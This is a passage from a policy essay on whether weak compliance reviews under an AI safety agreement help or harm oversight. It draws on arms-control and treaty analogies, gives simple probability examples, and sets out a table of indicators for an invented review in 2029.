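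Critics of soft agreements worry that a finding of full compliance will reassure people who should stay alarmed. A minister who reads that all ten developers "met" the evaluation commitment may conclude that their models are safe, when the finding means only that each evaluator reported before the release. The reports may also be unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to the wording of a test can significantly change how well a model does, and that no one can foresee every way in which a model might cause harm.

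Disaster can happen even when every party complies fully. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the international whaling convention. Its members kept within their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

A weak review does harm if it leads others to stop looking. Suppose that journalists, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies together have a 40% chance of finding a hidden model in a given year, and that a weak review has an independent 15% chance. If everyone keeps working as before, the combined chance is 1 − 0.60 × 0.85, or 49%. If the others relax after a clean finding and their chance falls to 20%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.80 × 0.85, or 32%, which is lower than the 40% without a review. In this example, the review does harm if the others' chance falls below about 29%.

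Defenders of weak reviews reply that such reviews can become stronger. FATF began in 1989 with peer review and rejected blacklists, but it started blacklisting countries in 2000. The trade system had authorised only one sanction before it moved to automatic retaliation. Creamer and Simmons found that reports under the human rights treaties have become more thorough and candid, and that more governments can collect the information they need.

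An American law made companies report whether certain minerals came from mines controlled by armed groups in the Congo. The first reports were nearly useless because most companies claimed they could not tell. But the duty to report led some of them to trace their suppliers, and auditors learned to certify mines. AI developers required to record the date of every incident and evaluation might build similar systems, which a stronger agreement could use later.

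This reply has merit, but it relies on systems that survived and improved. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held review conferences for half a century, but the latest three ended without agreement. The successes were also slow. FATF took eleven years to start using lists, and the trade system took nearly half a century to make retaliation automatic. If the most dangerous AI models arrive within a few years, a review that needs a decade to become effective will come too late.

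A weak review is better than none if its findings are worded narrowly enough. The finding on evaluation could read: "An evaluator reported on every listed model before release. The rapporteurs did not check for unlisted models or assess whether the listed ones are safe." The parties should also keep paying for outside evidence after a good year, because finance ministries will suggest cutting the funding then.

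### What to track over two cycles

An observer could use the invented 2029 review as a baseline and look again after the 2030 and 2031 reviews. The table uses Host State A's results.

| Indicator | Result in 2029 | Better result by 2031 | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' reports that came before first use | 6 of 7 | All | Evaluations get shorter |
| Days from discovering an incident to telling the regulator | 19, or possibly 22 | 5 or fewer | Developers put off "discovering" incidents |
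| Incidents that the developer disclosed before anyone else did | 1 of 1 | Most of a larger number | Victims haven't noticed the others |
| Reported dates that outside records confirm | The one date tested is in dispute | Nearly all of a random sample | Examiners test only the easy dates |
| Open points that rapporteurs closed on evidence | 1 of 2 | All, with none reworded and carried over | Rapporteurs set easier points |
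| Decisions elsewhere that rely on a finding | None | A changed law, a refused purchase or a new contract term | Officials cite findings to justify what they had already decided |

More reported incidents may be a good sign if developers are the first to disclose a larger share of them. If outsiders and developers together disclose six incidents in one review cycle, developers might be first with three (50%). If the total rises to twelve in the next cycle and developers are first with ten (83%), the number of reported incidents has doubled, but reporting has improved. An observer would still want to know whether developers had released more models, or more dangerous ones, in the second cycle.

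With so few developers, many of the changes will be due to chance. If each of the ten has a 70% chance of filing everything on time in any year, the number that do so will rise by two or more from one year to the next about 23% of the time, even if their behaviour hasn't changed. The observer should therefore combine results from all four host states and look for several indicators that move together.

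The secretariat should collect the same dates for at least a year before the first review, because developers may start to improve once they know it is coming. It should also follow a few developers outside the agreement. If those outsiders speed up their reporting just as much, the cause is more likely to be a new law or a frightening incident than the conference.

The observer should also check for changes to the technical annex. If the share of notices sent on time rises from 75% to 100% in the same year that the parties raise the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, the observer should recalculate the share under the old threshold before calling the rise progress.

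The last two indicators on the list are the hardest to fake and will probably take the longest to change. If every report arrives on time by 2031, but victims and journalists are still the first to reveal most serious incidents and no regulator, buyer or parliament has used a finding, the host states will have learned to pass a review without their developers changing how they behave.
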